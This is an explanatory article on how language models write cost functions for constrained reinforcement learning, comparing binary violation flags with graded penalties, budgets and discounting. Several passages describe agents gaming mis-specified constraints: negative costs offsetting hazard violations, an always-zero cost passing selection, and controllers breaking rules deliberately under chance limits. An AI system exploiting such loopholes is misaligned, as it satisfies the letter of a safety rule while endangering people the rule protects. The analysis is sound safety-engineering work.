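# Binary violation flags and graded penalties in cost code written by language models for constrained reinforcement learning

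## Constrained reinforcement learning and the cost programs language models write for it

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. Each step the agent takes earns a number called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour (its policy) to increase the total reward. Constrained reinforcement learning gives each step a second number, the cost, and looks for the policy that earns the most reward while keeping the total cost under a limit. Researchers use it when an agent should do a job well while following a safety rule.

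Until recently, an engineer had to write the program that computes the cost. A large language model can now write it. Given the sentence "stay 0.3 m from hazards" and a description of the robot's sensors, the model can produce a few lines of Python. The code might return 1 whenever the robot comes too close and 0 otherwise, or it might return a number that grows as the robot gets closer or breaks the rule more badly. Both are reasonable translations of the sentence, but they give the agent different problems to solve.

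### The constrained problem

The standard formalism is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to another after an action, and a reward function. The constrained version, as Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, set it out, adds one or more cost functions and a limit for each. A cost function has the same shape as a reward function: it takes a state, an action and the next state, and returns a number. With a single cost function c and a limit d, the two quantities of interest are

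J_r(π) = E[ Σ γ^t r_t ]  and  J_c(π) = E[ Σ γ^t c_t ],

the expected totals of reward and cost when the agent follows policy π. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. J_c is the cost return and d is the cost budget. A policy is feasible if J_c(π) ≤ d, and the task is to find the feasible policy with the highest J_r. If there are several costs, a feasible policy has to meet every limit.

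In this framework, a policy is "safe" if it is feasible, which depends only on c and d. A policy that drives a robot straight through a hazard can be feasible if c is small enough there, or if the robot does it rarely enough. Because J_c is an expectation, a policy with many clean episodes and an occasional very high-cost one can also be feasible. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) mentions stricter alternatives, such as limiting the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds some threshold, or limiting the average cost over the worst fraction of episodes. The paper's experiments use the plain expectation and sum undiscounted costs over episodes of fixed length, which makes the budget easier to interpret as an amount of cost per episode.

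### Why cost stays apart from reward

Ray and colleagues raise two objections to the simpler approach of subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward each time the agent does something unsafe and then running ordinary reinforcement learning. First, a designer cannot work out the right penalty before training just from knowing how much unsafe behaviour is tolerable. Too small a penalty yields an unsafe agent, and too large a one may yield an agent that learns nothing. Second, a fixed penalty does nothing to keep the agent within the rules during training, even if the final policy behaves well.

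*Safety Gym* (2019), OpenAI's post announcing the benchmark from the same research, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine in advance and trips pay well enough, the car learns to drive recklessly because it is profitable. In the constrained version, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets it. Lagrangian methods work this way, with an adjustable weight (the multiplier, λ) as the fine.

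Ray and colleagues also argue that, past a certain threshold, lowering the measure of danger no longer makes the system usefully safer, and that the budget marks this threshold. Reward has no equivalent threshold. They conjecture that cost functions will transfer between jobs better than rewards do, since "do not physically strike a human" applies to a robot whatever it is building.

The main objection to constrained reinforcement learning is that somebody still has to specify the cost. If the cost function is wrong, the agent will satisfy the wrong constraint, and the method will have moved the specification problem without solving it. Ray and colleagues take this criticism seriously and reply that constraints are compatible with methods that learn what people want from data. That seems right, but the approach still depends entirely on the cost function, which a language model is now writing.

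### The tasks most experiments use

Much of the experimental work uses one family of simulated tasks. Ray and colleagues built the original, Safety Gym, which the survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) counted among the most popular public benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning. After support ended for the software that linked Safety Gym to its physics simulator, Ji, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt it as *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) and added robots and tasks.

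In a typical task, a small robot called Point, which can turn and drive forwards or backwards, has to reach a goal on a floor with hazards, which are circles it can drive through but should avoid. When the robot reaches the goal, a new one appears elsewhere. The layout changes at random between episodes, so memorising a route does not help. According to the documentation for Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* tasks, an episode runs for 1,000 steps. The first constrained level has eight hazards and one vase, which the robot can hit without incurring a cost. The second has ten hazards and ten vases, all of which carry costs. The reward at each step is (D_last − D_now)β, the distance gained towards the goal times a constant, with a bonus on arrival.

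The cost is much cruder than the reward, which changes with every centimetre of progress. By default, Safety Gym returns a cost of 1 if the robot has done something unsafe on that step and 0 if it has not, so the cost stays at 0 right up to a hazard's boundary and then jumps. In their experiments, Ray and colleagues combine every kind of danger into this one number, so a step that clips the edge of a hazard gets the same cost as a step deep inside a hazard with a vase knocked over as well. The formalism doesn't require a binary cost, and Ray and colleagues left the cost functions configurable, but researchers inherit the 0/1 form. It also appears in newer tasks, such as one from Ji and colleagues in which a robot hand incurs a cost of 1 whenever a finger joint bends outside the range from −10° to 10°. In a second family, Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity* tasks, a simulated walker or swimmer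 has to move as fast as it can under a speed constraint.

Ji and colleagues set the cost budget at 25. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1 and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, the robot can average 25 unsafe steps per episode, or 2.5% of its time. On the easier constrained Goal task with the Point robot, the standard algorithm PPO, which ignores cost, earned a reward of 26.32 at a cost of 48.20, nearly double the budget. TRPO-Lagrangian, a related algorithm with an adjustable penalty, earned 18.99 at a cost of 22.87. Constrained Policy Optimization, the algorithm of Achiam and colleagues, earned 20.52 at a cost of 27.44. Ray and colleagues recommend ranking any agent over budget below every agent within it, which puts TRPO-Lagrangian first. A difference of a few cost units can therefore decide which policy ranks higher, and whoever writes the cost function chooses the size of a unit.

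### From a sentence to a cost

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues against writing costs by hand, because each new rule needs a new function written by someone who knows the environment. To write a cost for "keep away from things that could damage you", an engineer has to know every harmful object the robot might meet, and any object the engineer leaves out could damage the robot.

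Early methods that started from rules written as text trained a model to judge violations, and Lou and colleagues describe two of them. Prakash and colleagues trained a checker to predict whether the agent had broken a rule, but they needed a correct cost function to train it. Yang and colleagues avoided the need for that function by predicting which objects a rule concerned, but they had to model every object in the environment.

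Lou and colleagues replaced these with pre-trained language models. GPT-3.5 first condenses the user's rule into a short, plain statement, and a hand-made template turns the agent's current observation into a sentence. A smaller language model then converts the rule and the observation into vectors, and the method computes their cosine similarity, which is high when two texts mean similar things. The cost is 1 if the similarity exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. The threshold was 0.4 in a grid world with lava, water and grass, and 0.55 in a robot task from Safety-Gymnasium. The agent trained on these predicted costs with a Lagrangian version of PPO.

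The predictions were fairly good. On one grid-world layout, 89.8% of the steps that the method flagged were real violations, and it caught 98.0% of the real violations. Without fine-tuning the smaller model on pairs of rules, it caught only 86.6%. The condensing step also helped agents avoid violations. On a layout with a single safe path through lava, they averaged 3.2 violations per episode with it and 6.8 without it. Lou and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 directly whether each observation broke the rule, and both did worse than the similarity method. Those models are several generations old, so the result is weak evidence about how a current model would do.

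In some tasks, agents trained on predicted costs broke the rules less often than agents trained on the true cost. Lou and colleagues suggest this happened because the method probably flagged some risky but permitted actions, which the agents learned to avoid. If that is right, a cost that flags actions slightly too early can produce fewer violations than a perfectly accurate one, which is a reason to take early warnings seriously as a design choice.

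The method also computed a graded score, the cosine similarity between two sentences, but reduced it to a binary flag. This was probably wise, because there is no particular reason to expect the similarity to rise steadily as a robot approaches a hazard. The two environments needed different thresholds, which suggests that the raw score had no fixed meaning even as a measure of violation. A graded cost has to measure some quantity, and distance in metres is a much better candidate than sentence similarity. An engineer also still had to write the templates that turn observations into sentences, and a danger that the templates leave out cannot affect the cost.

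*Safe Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to teams of agents with a method called SMALL. Fine-tuned language models embed the written rules and predict violations, and SMALL uses these predictions as costs during training. On LaMaSafe, a benchmark that Wang and colleagues built for the purpose, agents trained with SMALL roughly matched strong baselines on task performance and broke the rules significantly less. Wang and colleagues claim no formal safety guarantee.

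The other approach is to have the language model write a program, which researchers first did for rewards. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) trace this development in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*. NVIDIA's Eureka gives a language model the source code of an environment, gets back a batch of Python reward functions, trains agents on them, and returns a written summary of the training so that the model can improve the best candidates. Its rewards beat those of human experts on most of the tasks its developers tried. Text2Reward, CARD and L2R also generate reward code, with different sources of feedback. With code, the language model runs only when someone needs a function, instead of judging every observation, so training proceeds at the speed of ordinary Python. A person can also read the code.

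Applied to costs, the pipeline goes like this. The user supplies the rule in words, a description of what the agent observes, and an instruction about the kind of function wanted. The language model returns the function, perhaps

```python
def cost(hazard_distances):   # metres, one entry per hazard
    return 1.0 if min(hazard_distances) < 0.3 else 0.0
```

and someone, or some other program, checks it. A constrained solver then trains an agent with this function in place of a hand-written one.

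In the Safety-Gymnasium Goal tasks, the robot receives 16 simulated lidar readings for hazards, each between 0 and 1, with a maximum range of 3, rather than distances in metres. Unless the prompt explains how a reading relates to a distance, the model has to guess which reading corresponds to "0.3 m", and code based on a wrong guess still runs.

Generated cost functions are harder to check than generated reward functions. Cardenoso and Caarls found that the average generated reward function fails, so getting a good one takes several runs and a way to pick the best. Eureka picks using a human-supplied measure of task success. If a pipeline instead trains an agent on each candidate cost function and keeps the one whose agent earns the most reward within budget, it will favour a function that always returns 0, because that function makes every policy feasible. The check therefore needs an independent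 judgement of what counts as a violation, such as a hand-written cost kept aside for testing, a set of labelled states, or a person who reads the code.

An independent check of that kind can catch a cost function that penalizes the wrong states, but it can't determine how large the penalty should be or whether it should start just before a violation. PROCO prompts the language model for a 0/1 function, while E²CFD prompts it for a graded one. No published study seems to have directly tested which form a user should request, by having one model write the same rule both ways and training agents on each version with the same solver. The available evidence consists of mathematical results about the two forms, experiments with hand-written costs, and a smaller number of experiments with generated code. Results from one of these do not necessarily apply to the others.

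## One rule written as a flag and as a graded penalty

Suppose a robot has to stay at least 0.3 m from hazards, and the program can read the distance to the nearest one. A margin function expresses this rule as a number h that is positive only when the robot breaks it. If h = 0.3 − distance, a robot 0.10 m from a hazard has a margin of 0.20 m, and a robot 0.50 m away has a margin of −0.20 m. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines its cost from a function of this kind, giving unsafe states, where h > 0, a cost of 1 and all other states a cost of 0.

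That is the plainest of at least six ways to write the rule:

```python
def margin(distance):             # h, in metres
    return 0.3 - distance

def violation_flag(distance):
    return 1.0 if margin(distance) > 0 else 0.0

def widened_flag(distance):
    return 1.0 if distance < 0.45 else 0.0

def hinge_cost(distance):
    return max(0.0, margin(distance))

def proximity_cost(distance):
    return max(0.0, (0.45 - distance) / 0.15)

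def flag_plus_slope(distance):
    h = margin(distance)
    return 1.0 + h / 0.3 if h > 0 else 0.0

def signed_margin(distance):
    return margin(distance)
```

The robot keeps the rule at 0.50 m and 0.40 m and breaks it at 0.29 m and 0.10 m. The six functions return these values:

| Form | 0.50 m | 0.40 m | 0.29 m | 0.10 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation flag | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Widened flag | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
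| Hinge cost | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Proximity cost | 0 | 0.33 | 1.07 | 2.33 |
| Flag plus slope | 0 | 0 | 1.03 | 1.67 |
| Signed margin | −0.20 | −0.10 | 0.01 | 0.20 |

At 0.40 m the robot has not broken the rule, but the widened flag already returns its full cost and the proximity cost returns a third of a unit. At 0.29 m the robot is 1 cm too close. The violation flag returns 1, as it would at the centre of the hazard, while the hinge cost returns 0.01.

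### Jumps, slopes and units

| Form | Zero when | Jump | Unit | What the programmer adds to the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation flag | distance ≥ 0.3 m | from 0 to 1 at 0.3 m | unsafe steps | only the size of the flag |
| Widened flag | distance ≥ 0.45 m | from 0 to 1 at 0.45 m | steps inside the wider circle | the 0.45 m |
| Hinge cost | distance ≥ 0.3 m | none | metres | harm proportional to depth |
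| Proximity cost | distance ≥ 0.45 m | none | buffer widths of 0.15 m | the 0.45 m and the slope |
| Flag plus slope | distance ≥ 0.3 m | from 0 to 1 at 0.3 m | none | the slope and its weight against the flag |
| Signed margin | distance is exactly 0.3 m | none | metres | credit for keeping clear |

A violation flag jumps at the boundary, which makes it sensitive to small errors there. If the distance reading is off by 1 cm, the flag can be wrong by a whole unit, whereas a hinge cost can be wrong by at most 0.01. Deeper in the violation region, the flag doesn't change with distance, so moving outwards helps only by bringing the exit closer.

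The two forms with a buffer have a different drawback. They make it harder to tell whether the robot broke the rule. A widened flag has the same value for a permitted step at 0.40 m and a bad violation at 0.10 m, so a log of these flags doesn't show how many violations occurred. Proximity costs preserve the distinction at each step, because any value above 1 means that the robot is closer than 0.3 m. This works only because the programmer divided by 0.15, the gap between the two thresholds. Adding up the costs loses the distinction, because three permitted steps at 0.40 m total 1, the same as one step on the 0.3 m line.

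The forms differ in how much more they penalize a deep violation than a shallow one. Under either flag, a step at 0.10 m has the same cost as a step at 0.29 m. The cost at 0.10 m is 1.6 times as high under the flag plus slope, 2.2 times under the proximity cost, and 20 times under the hinge. Squaring the hinge would raise the ratio to 400. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, squares the depth in a task where a two-legged walker must avoid stepping on hazard zones, so grazing a zone adds far less cost than landing in the middle of one. An engineer can offset the overall size of a cost by scaling the budget, but this does not change the ratio between deep and shallow violations.

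### What the rule leaves open

The rule contains one number. A violation flag needs only that number and a size, which is 1 by convention. Every other form of the cost requires at least one choice that the rule does not specify.

Using the hinge cost means treating harm as proportional to depth. The unit also matters, since measuring depth in centimetres instead of metres makes the cost 100 times as large. The documentation for PowerZoo, a library of simulated power-system tasks, sets a sensible convention, which is to write costs as max(0, value) in physical units. For example, the cost for an overheating data-centre zone is the number of degrees above the critical temperature. Tomilin and colleagues instead divide the depth by the hazard's radius, which for a 0.3 m hazard gives 0.03 and 0.67 where the plain hinge gives 0.01 and 0.20. They call this a proximity cost, but it is a hinge in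 the terms used here because it is zero everywhere outside the hazard.

The 0.45 m in the widened flag and the proximity cost does not come from the rule, although a language model that Xue and colleagues had told to be cautious chose the same distance for a rule with the same 0.3 m limit. The width of a buffer can matter a good deal. In *AutoCost*, He, Zhao and Liu (2023) tried safety margins of several widths around the hazards in Safety Gym. With a margin they label "3x", agents trained by two different constrained algorithms stopped breaking the rule altogether, but they earned much less reward than agents trained on a cost function found by automated search. A wide enough buffer can apparently eliminate violations, but the reward lost depends on its width, which the rule does not specify.

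Even the violation flag depends on where the distance is measured from. Safety-Gymnasium measures to the centre of the hazard, so if the hazard is a disc with a radius of 0.3 m, a robot within 0.3 m of the centre is inside the disc. Someone who hears "0.3 m from hazards" would probably measure from the edge, which keeps the robot 0.6 m from the centre and closes off four times the area. Measuring from the wrong point would affect all six forms equally, so using a graded cost would not correct the mistake.

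Experiments on the same benchmark can also use different forms of cost. The Safety-Gymnasium documentation defines the hazard cost as a weight times (size − distance), which is a weighted hinge, and the cost of touching a pillar, a solid obstacle, as a constant. He and colleagues also report using a hinge for hazards and a flag for pillars in their experiments. Safety Gym uses a flag for both by default. Anyone comparing published results on "hazards" therefore needs to check which cost the researchers used.

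### Why negative costs are dangerous

The signed margin looks like the most informative of the six, because an engineer can compute the other five from it and can't recover it from a flag. But constrained reinforcement learning sums costs over an episode, so the negative values on safe steps cancel the positive values on unsafe ones.

In the table of values, a step at 0.50 m contributes −0.20 and a step at 0.10 m contributes 0.20. A robot that spends 500 steps at each distance has a total cost of zero, the same as a robot that spends all 1,000 steps exactly on the 0.3 m line and never breaks the rule. At 3 m, the limit of the simulated lidar, the signed margin is −2.7, so one step there offsets thirteen steps at 0.10 m. An agent under this cost could offset time inside hazards by staying in open space, and the solver's output would show it within budget.

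He and colleagues had a similar problem with a different signed cost, the change in distance to the nearest hazard, which is positive when the robot approaches and negative when it retreats. With the budget set at zero, neither Constrained Policy Optimization nor a Lagrangian version of PPO eliminated violations. He and colleagues blame the negative values and conclude that a cost function must never go below zero. When they clipped the function at zero, violations fell to zero or close to it. Clipping was the only change to the function, so this is fairly good evidence, though it comes from one benchmark and doesn't test the signed margin itself.

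Programmers can also introduce negative costs when they reverse a rule. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) point out in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that a flag is easy to reverse. If a flag is 1 when the agent looks at a marker, then 1 minus the flag is 1 when it looks away. With a graded cost, a programmer may be tempted to flip the sign instead. In tasks where an episode can end early, this may give the agent a reason unrelated to the rule to prolong the episode and collect more credit.

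The margin function still works with solvers that use the largest value of h along a trajectory instead of the sum, because a safe step then can't cancel an unsafe one. For a solver that sums, the programmer should clip the margin at zero, which gives the hinge cost. The bigger obstacle is often that no margin exists, as when the program detects only whether the robot has touched a pillar. Xue and colleagues remark that a continuous violation function is unavailable in most practical applications, and they fall back on an h with two values, a negative one for safe states and a positive one for unsafe states.

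### Several rules in one program

Most robots have to follow more than one rule. Suppose this one must also keep its speed below 1.0 m/s, which gives a second margin, speed − 1.0. A program can combine the margins in three common ways:

```python
def combine_or(margins):
    return 1.0 if any(h > 0 for h in margins) else 0.0

def combine_sum(margins, weights):
    return sum(w * max(0.0, h) for w, h in zip(weights, margins))

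def combine_max(margins, scales):
    return max(0.0, max(h / s for h, s in zip(margins, scales)))
```

If the robot is 0.20 m from a hazard and moving at 1.2 m/s, it is 0.10 m too close and 0.2 m/s too fast. A flag that joins the two conditions with "or" returns 1. The sum, with both weights at 1, returns 0.30, which has no physical meaning because it adds a length to a speed. Taking the maximum also requires comparable margins. If the programmer divides each margin by its own threshold, the margins become 0.33 and 0.20, and the maximum is 0.33.

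If the robot then slows to 1.0 m/s without moving away from the hazard, the sum falls to 0.10, but "or" and the maximum do not change. Under either of these two, a robot already breaking one rule can break a second, or break the second less badly, without changing the cost for that step. With flags, "or" and the maximum give the same result, while the sum counts the rules broken.

The code above clips each margin before adding it to the sum. If a programmer adds first and clips afterwards, writing max(0, h₁ + h₂), a negative margin can again cancel a positive one, now within a single step. A robot 0.10 m too close to a hazard but 0.5 m/s under the speed limit would then have a cost of zero. Both versions run without error and look similar. Taking the maximum of the margins avoids this problem, because the largest margin is positive exactly when the robot has broken at least one rule.

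When one rule covers several hazards, its cost can likewise be either the maximum or the sum of their costs. Using the distance to the nearest hazard amounts to taking the maximum. Tomilin and colleagues add up the costs of all the hazards, so a robot where two hazards overlap incurs both. In the hardest level of their Goal task, some hazards are cylinders, whose cost rises from near zero at the edge as the robot moves deeper, and others are cubes, whose cost is the same anywhere inside.

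The weights in a summed cost determine how many minor violations equal one serious violation. MASA's *Cost Function*, a documentation page for a library of constrained reinforcement learning tools, gives an example that adds 10.0 for a collision and 0.1 for being near an obstacle. A hundred steps near obstacles therefore add as much to the total as one collision. That ratio may be reasonable, but nobody could derive it from "avoid collisions and keep clear of obstacles". Ray and colleagues judge the safety of a training run by its cost rate, the sum of all costs divided by the number of steps. They do so partly because, they argue, equal sums of cost usually mean equal risk, but with a weighted sum this is true only if the weights are right.

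Roy and colleagues tested how hard it is to find good penalty weights. An agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time, and avoiding running out of energy 99% of the time. They subtracted a weighted flag for each rule from the reward and tried seven values per weight. With only the marker rule, all seven weights kept the agent within the rule. After they added the lava rule, 2 of 49 combinations produced an agent that obeyed both rules and did the task well. With all three rules, none of 343 did. A finer search might have found some. The experiment also used fixed penalties on the reward rather than a cost with a budget. A Lagrangian solver would automatically adjust the overall weight of a combined cost, but it would leave the ratios between the rules as the programmer wrote them, and those ratios become harder to guess as rules accumulate.

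The agent can still trade one rule against another when the flags are joined by "or" instead of summed, because under any single limit it can use the whole allowance to break whichever rule gains it the most reward. The three rules in the example tolerate violations on 10%, 1% and 1% of steps. Joined by "or" under a limit of 12%, they would permit an agent to stand in lava 12% of the time. Tightening the limit to 1% would fix the lava problem, but the agent would then have to look at the marker 99% of the time, when the marker rule requires only 90%. No single limit reproduces the three rules, so Roy and colleagues give each rule its own flag, limit and multiplier.

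Separate budgets are the right choice whenever the tolerated amounts differ, the units don't match, or compliance with one rule shouldn't offset violations of another. However, someone must choose each limit, and the solver has more weights to adjust. Roy and colleagues found that with many constraints, their solver made little progress on the main task while it searched for a policy that met them all, and they had to add another constraint for success at the main task.

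One budget is enough for a group of identical hazards, because it doesn't matter which one the robot hits. It is also enough when the budget is zero and no cost can be negative, because the total is then zero only if every cost is zero. Xue and colleagues use a zero budget, so their generated programs that join a hazard rule and a pillar rule with "or" accept the same policies as two separate zero budgets would. In other cases, a program can return one cost per rule, to be combined later. Safety Gym and PowerZoo report the individual costs alongside a total.

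## What a cost budget means under each form

A cost budget has the same units as the cost. With a violation flag, a budget of 25 limits the expected number of steps per episode on which the robot breaks the rule. With a hinge cost, it limits the total depth of violation in metres. With a proximity cost, it limits a total measured in buffer widths, a unit the programmer defines. A user who asks a language model for a smoother cost but leaves the budget at 25 therefore changes the constraint, often by a large factor.

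### Three policies and a budget of 25

Suppose three policies control the robot that has to stay 0.3 m from hazards. Policy A cuts corners, spending 20 steps of every episode 0.20 m inside the limit. Policy B spends 40 steps only 0.02 m inside it. Policy C never breaks the rule but spends 200 steps at a distance of 0.40 m. On all other steps, each policy stays well clear. Their undiscounted cost returns are:

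| Form | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation flag | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| Widened flag | 20 | 40 | 200 |
| Hinge cost | 4.0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Proximity cost | 46.7 | 45.3 | 66.7 |
| Flag plus slope | 33.3 | 42.7 | 0 |

Under the violation flag, a budget of 25 makes A and C feasible and B infeasible. Under the hinge cost, all three policies are feasible, as is almost any other policy. A robot could violate the limit by 2 cm at every step of a 1,000-step episode and have a cost return of 20, which is still within the budget. Under the proximity cost, all three are infeasible, including C, which never breaks the rule.

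No hinge budget can accept A and exclude B, as the flag's budget does. A budget below 0.8 excludes both, and a budget between 0.8 and 4.0 accepts only B. The hinge ranks A and B in the opposite order from the flag, and changing the budget moves the cut-off without changing the ranking. The proximity cost ranks C worst, so any budget loose enough to accept C also accepts A and B. The flag plus slope accepts A and excludes B, but only if the engineer raises the budget to about 40.

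A count of violating steps depends on how long each step lasts, which the rule doesn't specify. *PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simulated power-system tasks, uses half-hour steps for running a transmission grid and five-minute steps for a data centre's power supply, so one violating step on the grid covers six times as much time as one in the data centre. If an engineer doubles a robot's control rate, the same path through a hazard has twice the cost under either a flag or a hinge. A flag also counts steps rather than incidents, so one 20-step incursion has the same cost as 20 separate one-step incursions.

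### The chance of breaking the rule at all

A budget on a flag can also limit the probability of a violation. Let N be the number of violating steps in an episode. Without discounting, the cost return is the expected value of N. Since N is at least 1 in any episode with a violation,

P(any violation) = P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N] = J_c.

A limit on the probability is hard to optimise directly. According to *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024), Ono and colleagues used this inequality to replace that limit with a limit on a sum, which standard methods can handle.

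At a budget of 25, the inequality is useless because no probability exceeds 1. One robot could break the rule on 25 steps of every episode, while another could break it on all 1,000 steps of one episode in 40 and never in the others. Both have an average cost return of 25, but the chance of a violation in a given episode is 100% for the first robot and 2.5% for the second.

The bound is informative when the budget is below 1. Achiam and colleagues used a budget of 0.1 in a task where a simulated robot collects apples and should avoid bombs. Each bomb hit adds a cost of 1, so a feasible policy can hit a bomb in at most about 11% of episodes. Without discounting, the limit would be exactly 10%.

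*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds the tolerated probability of a violation, δ, into the cost. In an episode of T + 1 steps, an unsafe step costs 1 − δ/(T + 1), a safe step costs −δ/(T + 1), and the expected total may not exceed zero. Without discounting, this is the same as putting a budget of δ on a flag. The negative costs are harmless here because they add up to at most δ in magnitude over an episode, whereas a signed margin can produce enough negative cost to offset many violations.

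The condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. Suppose a policy breaks the rule in one episode out of 200, for 25 steps each time. Its violation probability is 0.5%, which meets a 1% target, but its cost return is 0.125, far over a budget of 0.01.

Limiting the probability directly would avoid this, but once a robot has broken the rule in an episode, further violations do not raise the probability. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) shows that controllers under such a limit can break the rule deliberately, because an unsafe run can score better on the main task. In one test environment, the quantity the controller minimised averaged 0.96 on unsafe runs and 16.38 on safe ones. A summed flag still increases with each further violating step.

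The hinge cost gives a weaker guarantee. A step at least ε inside the limit adds at least ε to the total, so

P(a violation at least ε deep) ≤ J_c / ε.

With a hinge budget of 0.01 m, the chance that the robot goes 10 cm inside the limit is at most 10%. For a depth of 1 cm the bound is 100%, so it rules nothing out. The robot could even spend all 1,000 steps a hundredth of a millimetre inside the limit and still meet the budget. That would probably do no harm, but it means that meeting a positive hinge budget does not show that the robot usually follows the rule.

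### Converting a budget from one form to another

Suppose a graded cost is zero whenever the robot keeps the rule, and lies between two positive numbers a and b whenever the robot breaks it. Then on every step the cost is at least a times the flag and at most b times the flag. Adding up the steps gives

a · J_flag ≤ J_c ≤ b · J_flag.

If J_flag ≤ d/b, the right-hand inequality gives J_c ≤ d. If J_c ≤ d, the left-hand one gives J_flag ≤ d/a. So every policy that meets a flag budget of d/b also meets a graded-cost budget of d, and every policy that meets a graded-cost budget of d also meets a flag budget of d/a.

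The flag-plus-slope cost rises from 1 at the limit to 2 at the hazard's centre. At a budget of 25, every policy with at most 12.5 expected violating steps is feasible, and no policy with more than 25 is. Between those numbers, feasibility depends on how deep into the hazard the violations go. An engineer who wants severity to matter only a little can use a gentler slope. If the cost at the centre were 1.1, the two thresholds would be 22.7 and 25 steps.

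For the hinge cost, b is 0.3 but no positive a exists, because violations can be arbitrarily small, so only one side of the conversion works. The hinge budget must be 25 × 0.3 = 7.5 to allow every policy that meets a flag budget of 25. That budget also allows a robot that violates the limit by 7 mm for the whole episode.

A user who mainly wants to prevent violations needs only a cost that is never negative and is at least 1 on every violating step. A budget on such a cost also limits the number of violating steps. The widened flag, the proximity cost and the flag plus slope all meet this condition, but the two forms with a buffer make some safe policies infeasible, as they do with C.

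The proximity cost meets the condition only because of its scale. If a language model instead divides by 0.45, so that the cost runs from 0 at the edge of the buffer to 1 at the hazard's centre, the cost at the 0.3 m limit falls to a third. A budget of 25 could then permit almost 75 violating steps. A one-line test of the value at the limit seems worth adding for any generated cost with a buffer.

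In most of their tasks, Achiam and colleagues constrained the sum of the flag and a learned estimate of the chance that the robot would enter an unsafe state within the next 5 to 20 steps. This sum is an upper bound on the flag. Agents then kept closer to the limit on the original flag, and the improvement almost made up for the errors that the algorithm's approximations introduce. Those errors are a practical reason to constrain something slightly stricter than the rule, even when the rule is a plain count.

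### Discounted budgets

The calculations so far mostly count every step equally. Many solvers instead use a discounted cost return. If a robot breaks the rule on a steady fraction p of H steps, its discounted flag cost is

J_c = p (1 − γ^H) / (1 − γ).

For a violation rate of 2.5% over 1,000 steps, the undiscounted cost return is 25. The discounted return is 15.8 with γ = 0.999, 5.0 with γ = 0.995, and 2.5 with γ = 0.99. An engineer who copies a budget of 25 into a solver that discounts at 0.99 therefore permits violations on a quarter of all steps.

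Rescaling the budget to 2.5 corrects this for violations spread evenly over the episode, but the discounted sum still depends on when they happen. At γ = 0.99, a violation on step 500 adds less than 0.01. A robot could follow the rule until step 367, break it on each of the remaining 633 steps, and still have a discounted cost return of about 2.5. This would matter for a rule about hazards near the goal, because the robot reaches them late. Graded costs are discounted the same way, so a deep violation late in the episode can add less than a shallow one at the start.

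Discounting also weakens the probability bound. If the last step of an episode has weight γ^T, a single violation at that step adds only γ^T to the cost return, so the bound becomes P(any violation) ≤ J_c / γ^T. In the Point robot's apple task, an episode lasts 15 steps and γ is 0.995, so discounting makes little difference and the bound is the 11% given above. In the four-legged robot's version, an episode can last 500 steps and the cost limit is 0.2. The bound is then about 2.4, which is uninformative because a probability never exceeds 1.

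*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* shows that the error vanishes as γ approaches 1 for a fixed episode length, and that a tighter constraint restores the exact guarantee. For long episodes, the constraint must be much tighter. With 1,000 steps and γ = 0.99, limiting the probability of a violation to 1% requires a discounted flag budget of about 0.0000004. An undiscounted sum, or a γ much closer to 1, would make more sense.

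Published descriptions do not always make clear whether a budget applies to the discounted or undiscounted sum of costs. Tomilin and colleagues define the constraint in their CRAX benchmark with a discounted cost but evaluate the final policies by undiscounted cost per episode. Anyone reusing the budget has to find out which of the two the solver constrains.

### A budget of zero

Most of these differences disappear when the budget is zero, because a cost that can't be negative must then be zero on every step. The violation flag, the hinge cost and the flag plus slope are all zero exactly when the robot keeps the rule, so at a zero budget they have the same feasible policies, whatever the units, slopes or discounting.

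At a zero budget, the widened flag and the proximity cost forbid every step closer than 0.45 m to a hazard, so C becomes infeasible although it never breaks the rule. A language model that adds this buffer to a zero-budget cost effectively raises the required distance from 0.3 m to 0.45 m. If the goal lies 0.40 m from a hazard, no feasible policy can reach it.

Belzner and Wirsing (2021), in *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints*, define a safe episode as one with zero total cost. Their cost function is zero if the new state satisfies the rule and positive otherwise, so the total is zero exactly when no state in the episode breaks the rule. They note that the size of the cost could express how serious the violation is. They require a given level of confidence that the total is zero with at least a given probability, instead of limiting the average total.

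Their method checks a trained policy by running it repeatedly and counting the episodes with zero cost. All success probabilities are treated as equally plausible at the start, and their plausibility is updated after each episode. Testing stops once the policy is likely enough to meet the requirement or to fall short of it. For 95% confidence that at least 99% of episodes are free of violations, a policy needs 298 clean episodes in a row. But with a requirement this strict, the published stopping rule would reject the policy after its first clean episode, because the starting assumption already implies a 99% chance that the policy falls short. The user would have to set a minimum number of episodes before the test can reject anything. The test gives the same result for a flag and a hinge because it depends only on whether the total cost is zero. It is therefore a good acceptance test for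 policies that engineers trained on generated graded costs, provided that the cost used for testing has no buffer.

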